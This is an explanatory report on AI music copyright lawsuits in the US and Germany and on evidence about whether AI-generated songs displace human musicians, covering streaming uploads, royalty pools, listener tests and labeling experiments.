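The first major rulings concerned books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in a case that authors had brought against Anthropic in San Francisco. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), he held that training the company's Claude models on books was fair use, as was scanning purchased books for a permanent digital library, but that putting pirated books in that library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims.

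Alsup gave the dilution argument little weight. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. The authors also hadn't claimed that Claude gave users copies of their work. The music publishers and GEMA do make a similar claim about lyrics.

Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but rejected the schoolchildren comparison, because teaching children to write doesn't enable one person to produce countless competing works in almost no time. He thought market dilution would often defeat a fair use defence, and he listed songs among the works that AI could produce in such quantities. Meta won because the plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence that AI was diluting the market for their own work.

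Chhabria also thought that famous authors would probably keep their readers, while AI-generated books might prevent unknown authors from getting noticed. If music works the same way, the major labels may have trouble proving dilution with their best-known recordings. Listeners are unlikely to accept a generated track in place of Elvis Presley, though they might accept one as quiet piano music for studying.

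On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. It filed its opinion under seal, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026), but the opinion is now public.

Ross, a start-up, trained its AI search engine for legal research on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*). Each memo had a legal question and several passages from judgments that answered it well or badly. For many of the questions, the writers used headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters's database Westlaw. The trial judge found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes. Ross advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some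 law firms switched. The appeals court held that copying the headnotes was not fair use, because Ross used them for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw.

The Recording Industry Association of America and the National Music Publishers' Association filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters. They argued that AI music generators flood streaming services, displace human musicians and divert royalties to fictional bands. Suno also resembles Ross in an important way, since it trained on recordings and sells a service that makes more of them.

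But Montgomery-Reeves pointed out that Ross's system was not generative. It only found passages in existing judgments. A song generator creates new sound, which strengthens the argument that its purpose is transformative. But it also competes with the creative works it was trained on, whereas Ross gave its users judgments that nobody owned. Copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

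*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the ruling held by the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. That objection is serious for one-sentence summaries of legal points, but it hardly applies to songs.

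*AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Third Circuit refused on 2 December to rehear the case and that Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it. For now, the ruling binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. The judges hearing the music cases in Massachusetts, New York and California may follow the ruling but don't have to.

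Judges also disagree about whether lost licence fees count as harm. In the trial court's 2025 ruling against Ross, Judge Stephanos Bibas counted harm to a potential market for training data, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Alsup and Chhabria would not count such fees. Counting them can be circular, because an owner is entitled to a fee only if the developer needed permission.

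Music companies can now cite real licences, including Warner's with Suno, which are better evidence than a hypothetical market. But the argument is still partly circular, since an AI company may buy a licence because it thinks the law requires one, or to end an expensive lawsuit.

### The publishers' case against Anthropic

The publishing arms of Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in 2023. They allege that it copied lyrics to train Claude and that Claude reproduced lyrics for users. The songs include some by Beyoncé, the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys.

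In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop using the lyrics while the case continued. According to Brittain (2025), she said the publishers were asking her to define a market for training licences before anyone had settled whether training was fair use. That October she let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic is responsible when users get Claude to produce copyrighted lyrics, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers’ copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*.

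Both sides have now asked Lee to decide the main questions without a trial. The publishers filed Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) in March, asking Lee to find that neither the training nor the outputs were fair use. The motion concerns lyrics to 499 songs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks AI copyright cases.

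Anthropic replies that training on lyrics is fair use and that users cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Lee heard arguments on 21 October. The publishers' lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, said Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics in six months and that its output could crowd the market. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that Lee asked how Claude's ability to write lyrics threatened demand for the publishers' songs. Anthropic's lawyer, Sonal Mehta, said the publishers had identified no specific market harm. She called the training transformative because it helps Claude understand language for work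 in fields such as science and education.

The publishers' figure, which comes to about 650 requests a day, is weak evidence of dilution because a request doesn't show that anyone released a song or that an existing song lost a listener. Song generators are a much better test of the theory because their users publish finished tracks on the same services as the labels' recordings.

Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defence at that hearing and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She had not ruled by then.

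The publishers' second suit against Anthropic, which they estimate is worth $3 billion, is over sheet music and songbooks. On 4 November a judge dismissed their claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over lyrics from more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that the publishers may amend their complaint.

A win for Anthropic wouldn't necessarily help Suno, whose product is music. Most people use Claude for things unrelated to songs, so Anthropic can plausibly say it used lyrics for a different purpose. If Lee finds that even a general chatbot needed a licence for lyrics, Suno's position will look worse.

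### The labels' cases against Suno

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Massachusetts and Udio in New York in June 2024. The suit against Suno named 560 recordings as examples. The labels said they couldn't list more because Suno wouldn't disclose what it had trained on.

In its answer that August, Suno said it had trained on tens of millions of recordings, which presumably included the labels', and described the data as nearly all the music files of reasonable quality on the open internet. It argued that this was fair use.

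Suno also relied on a limit of copyright in sound recordings, which lets the owner stop people from copying the actual sounds but not from making a new recording that imitates them. A wedding band, for example, may imitate a Beatles recording as closely as it can if it has permission to use the song. The labels therefore have a weak claim against a generated track that only sounds like one of their records, and their case depends on the copies Suno made for training. A songwriter or publisher can more easily object to the track itself if it reproduces their melody.

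In 2025 the labels added a claim that Suno had taken recordings from YouTube by stream-ripping, which means saving a permanent copy of something a service only streams. They say Suno's tools bypassed YouTube's "rolling cipher", a changing code meant to prevent downloads.

After getting access to Suno's training data during the first case, the labels tried to add 61,026 works to the suit. Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV refused on 18 August 2026 and suggested a separate, related suit. Universal and Sony filed one on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, which they say Suno copied for training, many of them from YouTube. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) summarises the complaint. The labels also cite Deezer figures showing that AI tracks made up more than half of its new uploads in July 2026, which supports their dilution argument if those tracks compete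 for listeners.

The labels are seeking up to $150,000 for each recording, the legal maximum for wilful infringement, according to Le Fil IA's *Suno veut faire la paix avec l’industrie musicale, Sony et Universal attaquent* (2026). That comes to $84 million for 560 recordings and about $9 billion for 60,202. At the usual minimum of $750 a work, the 60,202 recordings would come to about $45 million. If the labels won on every recording, the court would set the figure within that range, so the number of works gives them a great deal of bargaining power.

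The second suit came nine days after Suno launched v6, which it presents as its licensed generation of models. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the labels accuse Suno of finding a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. No court has tested this allegation. In principle, a developer could train a new model on songs generated by an older one, so that the new model benefits from the original recordings without ever processing them. If the labels can prove something like this, retiring the older models won't have solved Suno's legal problem.

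Suno answered on 20 October. It admitted that it had trained its models on millions of recordings and had downloaded audio from YouTube with a tool called YT-DLP. It denied that this was unlawful and denied the labels' remaining allegations. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) describes Suno's other defences. On fair use, Suno argues that any copying was done to make a new product, in a back-end process the public never saw.

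The back-end argument has some support in earlier cases. Courts have allowed developers to copy software in private to learn how to make compatible products, and Google to scan millions of books for a search engine. But Google's search engine didn't produce substitutes for the books, and Ross also copied in private. The argument is probably better at showing that Suno didn't publish the labels' recordings than at showing that it didn't harm the labels.

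Suno also accuses the labels of copyright misuse, which means using a copyright to control things it doesn't cover. It says they want to extend a monopoly over music. Owning most of the world's popular recordings isn't misuse in itself, but the accusation points to a weakness in the dilution theory, because the labels are objecting partly to songs that copy nothing of theirs. Judges have to decide whether those songs count as harm from Suno's copying or just new competition.

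Because of the YouTube admission, the labels can compare stream-ripping to piracy, and Alsup treated pirated copies more harshly than purchased ones. Suno can reply that the recordings were already free for anyone to hear. Stream-ripping may also violate section 1201 of the Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technology that controls access to a work.

Section 1201 doesn't ban bypassing technology that only prevents copying, so the claim depends largely on whether the rolling cipher also controls access. Anyone can play most YouTube videos without paying, which suggests that the cipher only prevents copying. The labels can argue that it prevents access to the underlying file. Many courts treat circumvention as separate from infringement, so Suno could win on fair use and still lose this claim.

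On 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause the second suit until the court decides the first. Suno argued that both cases raise the same issues, including dilution and the cipher, and that a ruling in one may settle much of the other (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026). In August, Saylor had himself mentioned a possible pause.

The same day, Saylor moved the deadlines in the first case. Expert witnesses' initial reports are due on 28 January 2027, and motions asking the court to decide the case without a trial are due on 22 June. Earlier in 2026, those motions had been due on 14 August, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v Anthropic* (2026). Saylor will need to read both sides' arguments after June, so a fair use ruling may not come until late 2027 or 2028.

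### Settlements and licences

Warner settled with Suno in November 2025 and became its partner. The companies didn't disclose what Suno paid. Suno agreed to retire its older models, limit downloads to paying subscribers and cap their monthly downloads. Warner's artists and songwriters can choose whether to let Suno's users use their voices, names, likenesses and compositions. BMG and the distributor Believe also worked with Suno on its v6 model.

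Udio settled with Universal in October 2025 and with Warner the next month. Its agreement with Universal was for a new subscription service, a "walled garden" where people can make and play songs but can't take them elsewhere. Udio stopped users from downloading their songs soon after the settlement, except during a short period when they could save existing ones.

The difference between these deals matters to people who create AI artists, because a licence can make a generator's training lawful and still end the kind of career that the AI Music Awards celebrate. Jones could release Monet's songs on Spotify and send them to radio stations only because she could take them out of Suno. If every generator kept songs on its own platform, creators could still make songs for themselves and other users, but AI songs would mostly disappear from the charts.

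Sony has not settled with Suno or Udio. Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports that Sony filed a second suit in New York over thousands of recordings after the court refused to let it expand the first. The defendant appears to be Udio, which Sony has been suing there since 2024. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno together in Massachusetts.

A label's licence doesn't necessarily cover everyone with rights in a song. Warner can license recordings it owns, but another company may publish the composition, and a song with several writers may have several publishers. Performers may also disagree with the label about the money, and the American Federation of Musicians has sued Warner and Universal over their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

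Independent musicians have no large company to negotiate for them. Some have brought proposed class actions against Suno and Udio, and in 2026 they also sued Google over its generator. The settlements with Warner and Universal don't resolve those claims.

### GEMA's cases in Munich

On 11 November 2025, GEMA won the first major European ruling on a chatbot's use of music. The Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in the lyrics to nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Helene Fischer's "Atemlos durch die Nacht". ChatGPT had produced much of the lyrics in response to simple prompts.

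OpenAI argued that its models hold patterns learned from the whole training set, not copies of particular texts, and that users were responsible for what they asked ChatGPT to produce. The court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that a lyric the model can reliably reproduce is fixed in the model's parameters, and that this counts as a copy even though nobody can read it there. It held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the company had chosen the training data and built the model.

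German law allows developers to copy works for text and data mining, which means analysing them automatically to find patterns. The court accepted that this exception could cover preparing a training set, but not memorising the lyrics. The ruling was open to appeal, and OpenAI disputed it.

Only a week earlier, the High Court in London had taken a different view in Getty Images' case against Stability AI. It held that an image model was not an infringing copy because it didn't store the pictures it had learned from. The two cases involved different laws and evidence, and the German case included clear examples of memorised text. Whether a model contains copies may therefore depend partly on how well it has memorised the work.

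GEMA sued Suno in January 2025, and the Munich court ruled for GEMA in that case too. GEMA complained that Suno had generated tracks very similar to famous songs in its repertoire, such as Alphaville's "Forever Young", Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool" and Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". Because GEMA represents writers and publishers, its complaint was about melodies and words, so it didn't face the American labels' difficulty with recordings that merely imitate others.

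Neither German case helps much in predicting how Saylor will rule. Germany has specific exceptions to copyright but no general fair use doctrine, and GEMA based both cases on recognisable copies in the output. The American labels have the harder task of showing that training was unlawful even when the resulting songs don't resemble any particular existing song.

### Elvis Presley, Eminem and the right to a voice

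Suno faced more lawsuits in autumn 2026 from groups that own music rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's tracks, Chen (2026) reports in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*. Their claims, also unproven, include one over voice imitation under Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act.

Copyright doesn't protect a voice, so singers have had to rely on state laws about using a person's identity. Bette Midler did this after Ford hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a car advertisement. An appeals court ruled in 1988 that Midler could sue, although Ford had permission to use the song. Tennessee's law, in force since July 2024, protects voices more explicitly and covers simulated ones. Its protection can also continue after a singer's death, which matters for Elvis Presley, who died in 1977.

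The act applies to people who knowingly publish an unauthorised imitation. It also applies to companies that supply the software, but only if the tool's primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A website selling an Elvis voice model would clearly meet that test. Suno makes songs in thousands of styles, so the plaintiffs may have a stronger case if they can show that Suno itself made recognisable imitations available to the public.

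Suno's block on artists' names and its checks on voice models are also evidence that it doesn't want to sell imitations. But they aren't a complete answer, because listeners can recognise Presley's voice even if nobody typed his name.

A ruling on voices could affect AI artists more directly than a ruling on training. Monet is an invented persona, but a singer who thought Monet's voice imitated her own could sue both Suno and the people releasing the songs. She would have to show that listeners recognise the voice as hers and not just as a familiar style of R&B singing. A licence from a record label might not protect the creator, because the right to a voice usually belongs to the singer.

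## Whether AI songs displace human musicians, 2024 to 2026

Songs from a fully licensed generator could also take work from human musicians, so the training lawsuits can't resolve whether AI songs do. The table lists four ways musicians could lose out to AI songs.

| Loss | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Streams | A listener plays a generated ballad instead of a human singer's | Fewer plays for comparable human artists |
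| Share of royalties | AI tracks draw on the same pot of money, even if the singer keeps all her plays | AI tracks' share of paid streams |
| Attention | An AI song takes a chart place or a playlist slot | Fewer listeners discovering new human artists |
| Commissions | A café chain generates its background music instead of paying a composer | Fewer bookings and lower fees |

The number of AI songs is weak evidence for any of these losses. If Telisha Jones could never have afforded a band and a singer for her poems, Xania Monet's recordings took no bookings from session players. The recordings may still take listeners from other R&B singers.

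### Many uploads, few listeners

Deezer publishes the most detailed figures. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that by October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days was more than half of all new music. These tracks accounted for only 1 to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters upload music and have automated accounts play it to collect royalties. Generated tracks suit this because they are cheap enough to make by the thousand, which lets fraudsters keep the plays on each one low.

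Uploads of AI-generated tracks have grown quickly. Michigan Public (2025) reported nearly 30,000 a day in August 2025. Deezer (2025) announced more than 50,000 a day that November, or 34% of new tracks. By April 2026, the figures were nearly 75,000 and 44%, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026).

If the 50,000 AI tracks uploaded each day in November were 34% of the total, there were about 97,000 other tracks a day. The same calculation for April gives about 95,000. AI tracks therefore seem to have added to human uploads over those months rather than replaced them, though the remainder includes any AI songs that Deezer's software missed. Michigan Public's rounder figures for August imply about 120,000 other tracks a day, so the number may have fallen earlier.

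Visual artists reacted differently in at least one case. The website DeviantArt introduced an image generator in November 2022 and made its users' work available for training by default. Lin finds in *Hiding From Generative AI* that digital artists then published 21% fewer works there, compared with people who post handmade crafts. They may have done this to keep their work out of the training data, rather than because they were losing customers.

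Apple Music's figures resemble Deezer's. An Apple executive said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks the service receives are entirely AI-made, but that they get less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*. In a letter to the industry in May, Apple said AI music made up "significantly less than 1%" of plays, according to Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter*.

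Deezer's low share is an imperfect measure of what listeners want, because the company keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations. It also counts only fully generated music, so its figures exclude songs with a human singer and a generated band. But listeners who want AI songs can still search for them, and few seem to do so. Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, told Michigan Public that his team had wondered whether the uploads came from a new musical scene or a change in young people's taste. By August 2025 they had found neither, and much of the material was essentially spam.

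AI songs are nevertheless reaching more people. According to Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026), Deezer checked the playlists of over 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026 and found at least one fully AI-generated track in 57% of them. An earlier check had found such tracks in 43%, according to The Decoder's *Free Deezer tool lets users on any streaming service check their playlists*. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists had none. One AI song among several hundred takes very little from human musicians, but most of these listeners probably didn't know they had chosen one.

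### The effect on a $1 billion royalty pool

Many streaming services pay royalties pro rata, dividing one pool of money among tracks according to their share of all streams. An AI song can therefore reduce a singer's income without taking any of her plays, because the same money is spread over more streams.

Suppose a service has $1 billion to share out, and AI tracks get 2% of streams, the middle of Deezer's range. If the service pays for all of those streams, the AI tracks earn $20 million. If 85% of the streams are fraudulent and the service excludes them, the remaining 15% earn about $3 million. The table also shows the effect on a human artist who would have earned $50,000 with no AI tracks on the service, assuming her own plays don't change.

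| AI tracks on the service | Paid to AI tracks | Paid to the human artist |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50,000 |
| 2% of streams, all paid | $20 million | $49,000 |
| 2% of streams, 85% of them excluded as fraudulent | About $3 million | About $49,850 |

On these figures, catching fraud matters more to her than whether listeners like AI music. She loses $1,000 if the service pays for every stream, including fraudulent ones, and about $150 if it catches all the fraud. That would change if people chose AI songs in large numbers. With 20% of legitimate streams, AI tracks would draw $200 million and she would earn $40,000.

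The example leaves out several things:

- **Uneven losses.** A pianist who records music for studying could lose far more than 2% of her plays, while a famous singer might lose none.
- **Who gets the money.** Some of the $3 million goes to people such as Jones, who are also creators.
- **Imperfect detection.** The 85% is Deezer's upper figure for 2025, and another service may catch less.
- **Other payment rules.** Spotify pays nothing for the recording of a track with fewer than 1,000 streams in a year, and Deezer gives extra weight to artists with a regular audience.
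- **The size of the pool.** Subscribers might pay less for a service full of AI music, or cancel.

ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), by three researchers who ran experiments on the subject, argues that one song with a million streams is economically the same as a million songs with one stream each. That holds for a simple pro-rata royalty pool, but the million songs would earn nothing under Spotify's minimum stream requirement. Rules like this weaken the incentive to flood a service with songs, though they also deny royalties to human musicians with very small audiences.

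### Whether listeners can tell

An AI song can replace a human-made one wherever listeners can't tell them apart and don't check who made them. The most quoted result comes from an online survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, which the polling company Ipsos ran for Deezer in October 2025. Participants heard two AI songs and one human-made song, and 97% couldn't tell the difference.

If passing the test meant identifying all three songs correctly, someone who flipped a coin for each would pass 12.5% of the time. Only 3% of the listeners passed, which is worse than chance, so at least one of the songs was probably misleading. Three songs are also too few to show how well people do in general.

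In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues ran a more careful test. They paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit with songs by independent artists from a collection that predates Suno. Each listener judged two random pairs and two pairs chosen because the songs sounded alike. A final pair, which included the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, served as an attention check. The analysis covered 308 people.

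Listeners correctly picked the AI song from a random pair 53% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics. This is probably because songs in the same style are easier to compare, and many listeners said they had paid attention to the voices. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music.

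Those percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which people said that both songs were AI, that neither was, or that they couldn't decide. If those answers count as failures, listeners identified the AI song about a third of the time. They were also listening closely for the AI song, which few people do when they have music on in the background.

Musical training doesn't always help listeners much in judging who or what composed a melody. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, played 18 short melodies to 71 people with musical training and found only a very small link between the listeners' guesses and the actual composers.

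Listeners can even mistake human music for AI music and AI music for human music. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), listeners compared a calm piece by a person with one by AI. About 80% took the human piece for AI, and 77% took the AI piece for human. Of the 34 people who preferred the AI piece, 32 thought a person had composed it. Because the comparison used only one piece of each kind, it doesn't show how common such confusion is.

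The songs in the two larger tests are also old for this technology. The Reddit collection ends in February 2025, and Suno has since released several new models, including v6. Listeners would probably find current AI songs harder to identify.

Still, an AI song that passes for human isn't necessarily a substitute for a particular musician. Most people couldn't tell an unfamiliar soul singer from three others, but her fans follow her for her life, her concerts and the songs they already know. A musician whose listeners don't know her name, such as a composer of sleep music, is much easier to replace.

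### Whether an AI label changes what listeners like

If listeners like a song less once they know it is AI-made, labeling AI songs could protect human musicians. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *When Music is Made by AI*, tested this with 1,248 German-speaking listeners of pop and electronic dance music. They varied whether a song was made by a human or by AI, and whether listeners were told. Listeners who weren't told slightly preferred the AI songs and would have paid about the same for either kind. Telling listeners that a song was AI-made reduced how much they liked it and how much they would pay for it.

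Pop listeners accounted for most of that drop, according to ProMarket. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 425 people and only electronic dance music, disclosure made no difference, perhaps because listeners already expect machines to be used in that genre.

Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, asked 300 US adults whether they imagined a story while listening to short piano pieces. Humans composed half the pieces and AI software composed the other half, but some of the labels were false. People imagined a story for 57% of the pieces labeled "human" and 50% of those labeled "AI". Their engagement with the story was also lower for pieces labeled "AI", at 3.23 on a six-point scale compared with 3.42. Whether a human or AI had actually composed the piece made no clear difference.

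*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) describes an experiment with 178 listeners and 76 instrumental excerpts, all made by AI. One group was told the music was AI-generated and rated how much they liked it at 2.88 out of 5 on average. A second group was told it came from film soundtracks and gave it 3.18. A third group, which had to guess whether each piece was made by a human or AI, gave it 2.87. Suspicion alone may lower the ratings, or people may just like soundtracks.

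After Stammer and colleagues accounted for listeners' attitudes to AI and their personalities, the gap shrank from 0.30 to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. This leaves the size of the effect uncertain but doesn't show that it is zero. The choice of generator mattered much more, since listeners rated Suno's tracks about 0.6 points higher than those from Stable Audio, a rival model. Better software could easily raise ratings by more than a label lowers them.

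Another recent experiment used songs with singing and found that the label had no effect. In *Moral echoes*, Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026) played three Norwegian songs to 400 English speakers in Britain and the United States. Half of the listeners read that a human musician had made and performed the songs, and half that an AI model had. The two groups' ratings for liking, beauty and emotion didn't differ, although listeners rated songs lower after reading that the maker had behaved immorally. Most of them presumably couldn't understand the Norwegian lyrics, so the study doesn't show how people would react on learning that a machine had written a lyric about grief.

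The results are easier to reconcile if the effect of knowing that music is AI-generated depends on the kind of music and on whether people have heard it. A review, *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, describes an experiment in which an AI label reduced liking for human-sounding classical music but not consistently for electronic music. *Liking Without Endorsing* reports three experiments in which people expected less of AI-generated music before hearing it, but its authorship mattered less once they had heard it.

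AI labels probably protect musicians most when people choose what to play before hearing it, such as when they pick an album or follow an artist, and less when a playlist starts songs automatically. Subscribers pay nothing extra for each song, so being less willing to pay for AI music affects musicians only if people change how they listen or what they subscribe to. None of these experiments tracked whether listeners later played fewer songs by people.

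### Earnings, forecasts and missing commissions

In the second Deezer and Ipsos survey, which Wendel published in November 2026, 69% of 9,000 people in eight countries said that fully AI-generated music threatens artists' livelihoods. But the public has no special knowledge of musicians' incomes, and Deezer has a commercial interest in the issue because it sells AI detection to other companies.

The best earnings study so far, economist Christos Makridis's *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (2026), ranked US artistic occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. The study used federal data on wages and employment from 2017 to 2024, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026). If AI were reducing artists' pay, the more exposed occupations should have fallen behind after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.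 In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis reports little evidence of a broad fall in earnings.

This is reassuring about artists in general but is weak evidence about song generators. The ranking reflects what chatbots can do, which matters more to a copywriter than to a drummer. The data also end in 2024, when Suno and Udio were new, and one of the main sources is a survey of employers that leaves out the self-employed. Pay may also lag behind changes in the work itself. In *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, Makridis sees signs that creative work is already being reorganised and suggests that artists may have to put in more time before their pay adjusts.

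The best-known forecast is much gloomier. CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators, published it in 2024 with the consultancy PMP Strategy. It estimated that nearly 25% of music creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, would be at risk by 2028. Revenue at risk may not be lost, and CISAC represents the people who would lose it.

Royalties have risen since then. CISAC's *Global Collections Report 2025* shows that collections for all the arts grew by 6.6% in 2024 to a record of nearly €14 billion. Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024* reports that music brought in €12.59 billion of that, up 7.2%, and that digital music royalties rose by 10.8%. The growth came from more streaming subscribers and higher prices.

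These figures don't refute the forecast. If music royalties kept growing at 7.2% a year, they would reach about €16.6 billion in 2028. Subtracting the forecast loss of €4 billion leaves €12.6 billion, almost exactly the 2024 total. So even if the full loss occurred, the published figures might show several flat years rather than a collapse. The forecast will start to look wrong if royalties are still growing at their old rate in 2027 and 2028.

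Total revenue can also rise while some individuals earn less. US music publishers took in $7.3 billion in 2025, according to an industry figure linked in NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many songwriters earned less. Royalties also don't include the fees singers get for recording demos or guitarists get for studio sessions.

Displacement seems most likely in the work that earns those fees, but the evidence there is also the thinnest. Clients who commission music for an advert or a training video usually want something suitable, cheap and quick, and the audience rarely asks who wrote it. Iversen (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled music generation in marketing and consumer response*, tested AI music for digital advertising with a survey and a trial in live adverts. In the survey, AI-generated music could match human compositions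 for quality. That gives advertisers a reason to switch, but it doesn't show how many have.

A composer also can't easily prove this kind of loss. A company that generates its own music doesn't tell composers that it considered hiring one, and a small company might otherwise have used a cheap track from a stock library rather than hire a composer. The most useful evidence would be several years of bookings and fees for session players, demo singers and composers of background music, broken down by type of work, but no study of song generators seems to have collected it.

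### The musicians' union and the settlement money

Some musicians may lose work to AI models trained on their own playing. The American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner in federal court in New York in June 2026. According to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*, the union says the companies broke its collective agreement by licensing recordings to the AI companies Suno and Udio without paying the musicians who played on them.

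Session musicians usually don't own the recordings they play on, so they can't license or withhold them. Their claim rests on Article 21(a) of the Sound Recording Labor Agreement, their union's contract with the labels. Houghton (2026), in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*, explains that a label must notify the union and negotiate payment for a "new use" of a recording. The union says training a commercial music generator is a new use.

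Universal said it wanted to resolve the matter through negotiation, and Warner said it was disappointed, according to Nyheter24's *Musikjättar stäms över AI-pengar* (2026). In August the labels asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Article 21(a) sets no rate for AI, so the two sides should settle payment in contract talks rather than in court.

The union's reply in September partly accused the labels of hypocrisy. When they sued Suno and Udio in 2024, the labels said AI harmed human creators, but once they had licensing deals, they claimed those same people were owed nothing. This is a good public argument, but the case depends on the contract. The missing rate seems a poor excuse for not notifying the union, if the article does require notice, but it is a better reason for a judge not to set the amount.

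As of mid-September, Judge Edgardo Ramos was considering the labels' request. Houghton expects that if Ramos grants it, the musicians will have to negotiate AI terms from scratch. If Ramos refuses, the labels may have to disclose their deals and the recordings they handed over, and the public could then learn how much money is at stake.

The suit resembles the union's campaign of the 1940s, which won a fund for musicians but didn't stop recorded music. A win now would pay people for past recordings but wouldn't bring back session work. It also wouldn't help musicians who never worked under the agreement, including most independent artists.

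Payment could speed up displacement, according to a theoretical model in Yao (2026), *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*. In the model, a platform sells creators' work alongside the output of an AI trained on it. If the platform doesn't pay for training data, a creator who loses all her customers will leave and take her data with her, so the platform sets prices that keep some customers buying from her. If it has to pay for data, a weaker creator can stay only as a data supplier, and the AI takes over all her sales.

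The argument assumes that creators have leverage because they can withdraw their work. Session players whose recordings belong to Universal can't withdraw their work, and neither can a songwriter whose music a developer has already copied. The model fits a future service that musicians can join or leave much better than it fits the union's case. It gives a reason to examine how a payment scheme affects people's work as well as how much it pays, but it doesn't measure what has happened to musicians.

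### New creators and new income

Song generators also let people release music when they otherwise couldn't. Ava Bently's creator can no longer sing, and Jones had poems but no band. They benefit even if someone else loses. Jones also has a record deal, though very few Suno users will get one.

Many people who use AI to make music are already musicians. *Threat or opportunity?*, an AlphaGalileo article about the European research project FAIRMUSE, reports that more than a third of music creators use AI tools, and NPR mentions Grammy-winning producers who use song generators. But "AI tools" is a broad term that can include software for cleaning up a vocal, so the creators who use them aren't necessarily generating songs.

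Nobody seems to have measured how much new income AI songs bring in total. Streaming royalties are a poor measure of it, because in a pro-rata pool an AI song's earnings reduce other people's unless the song attracts new subscribers. Income from outside the pool, such as concerts or a record company's investment, could be new money for music. Fees paid to Suno are also new spending, but they reach other musicians only through licences or if the user later hires someone.

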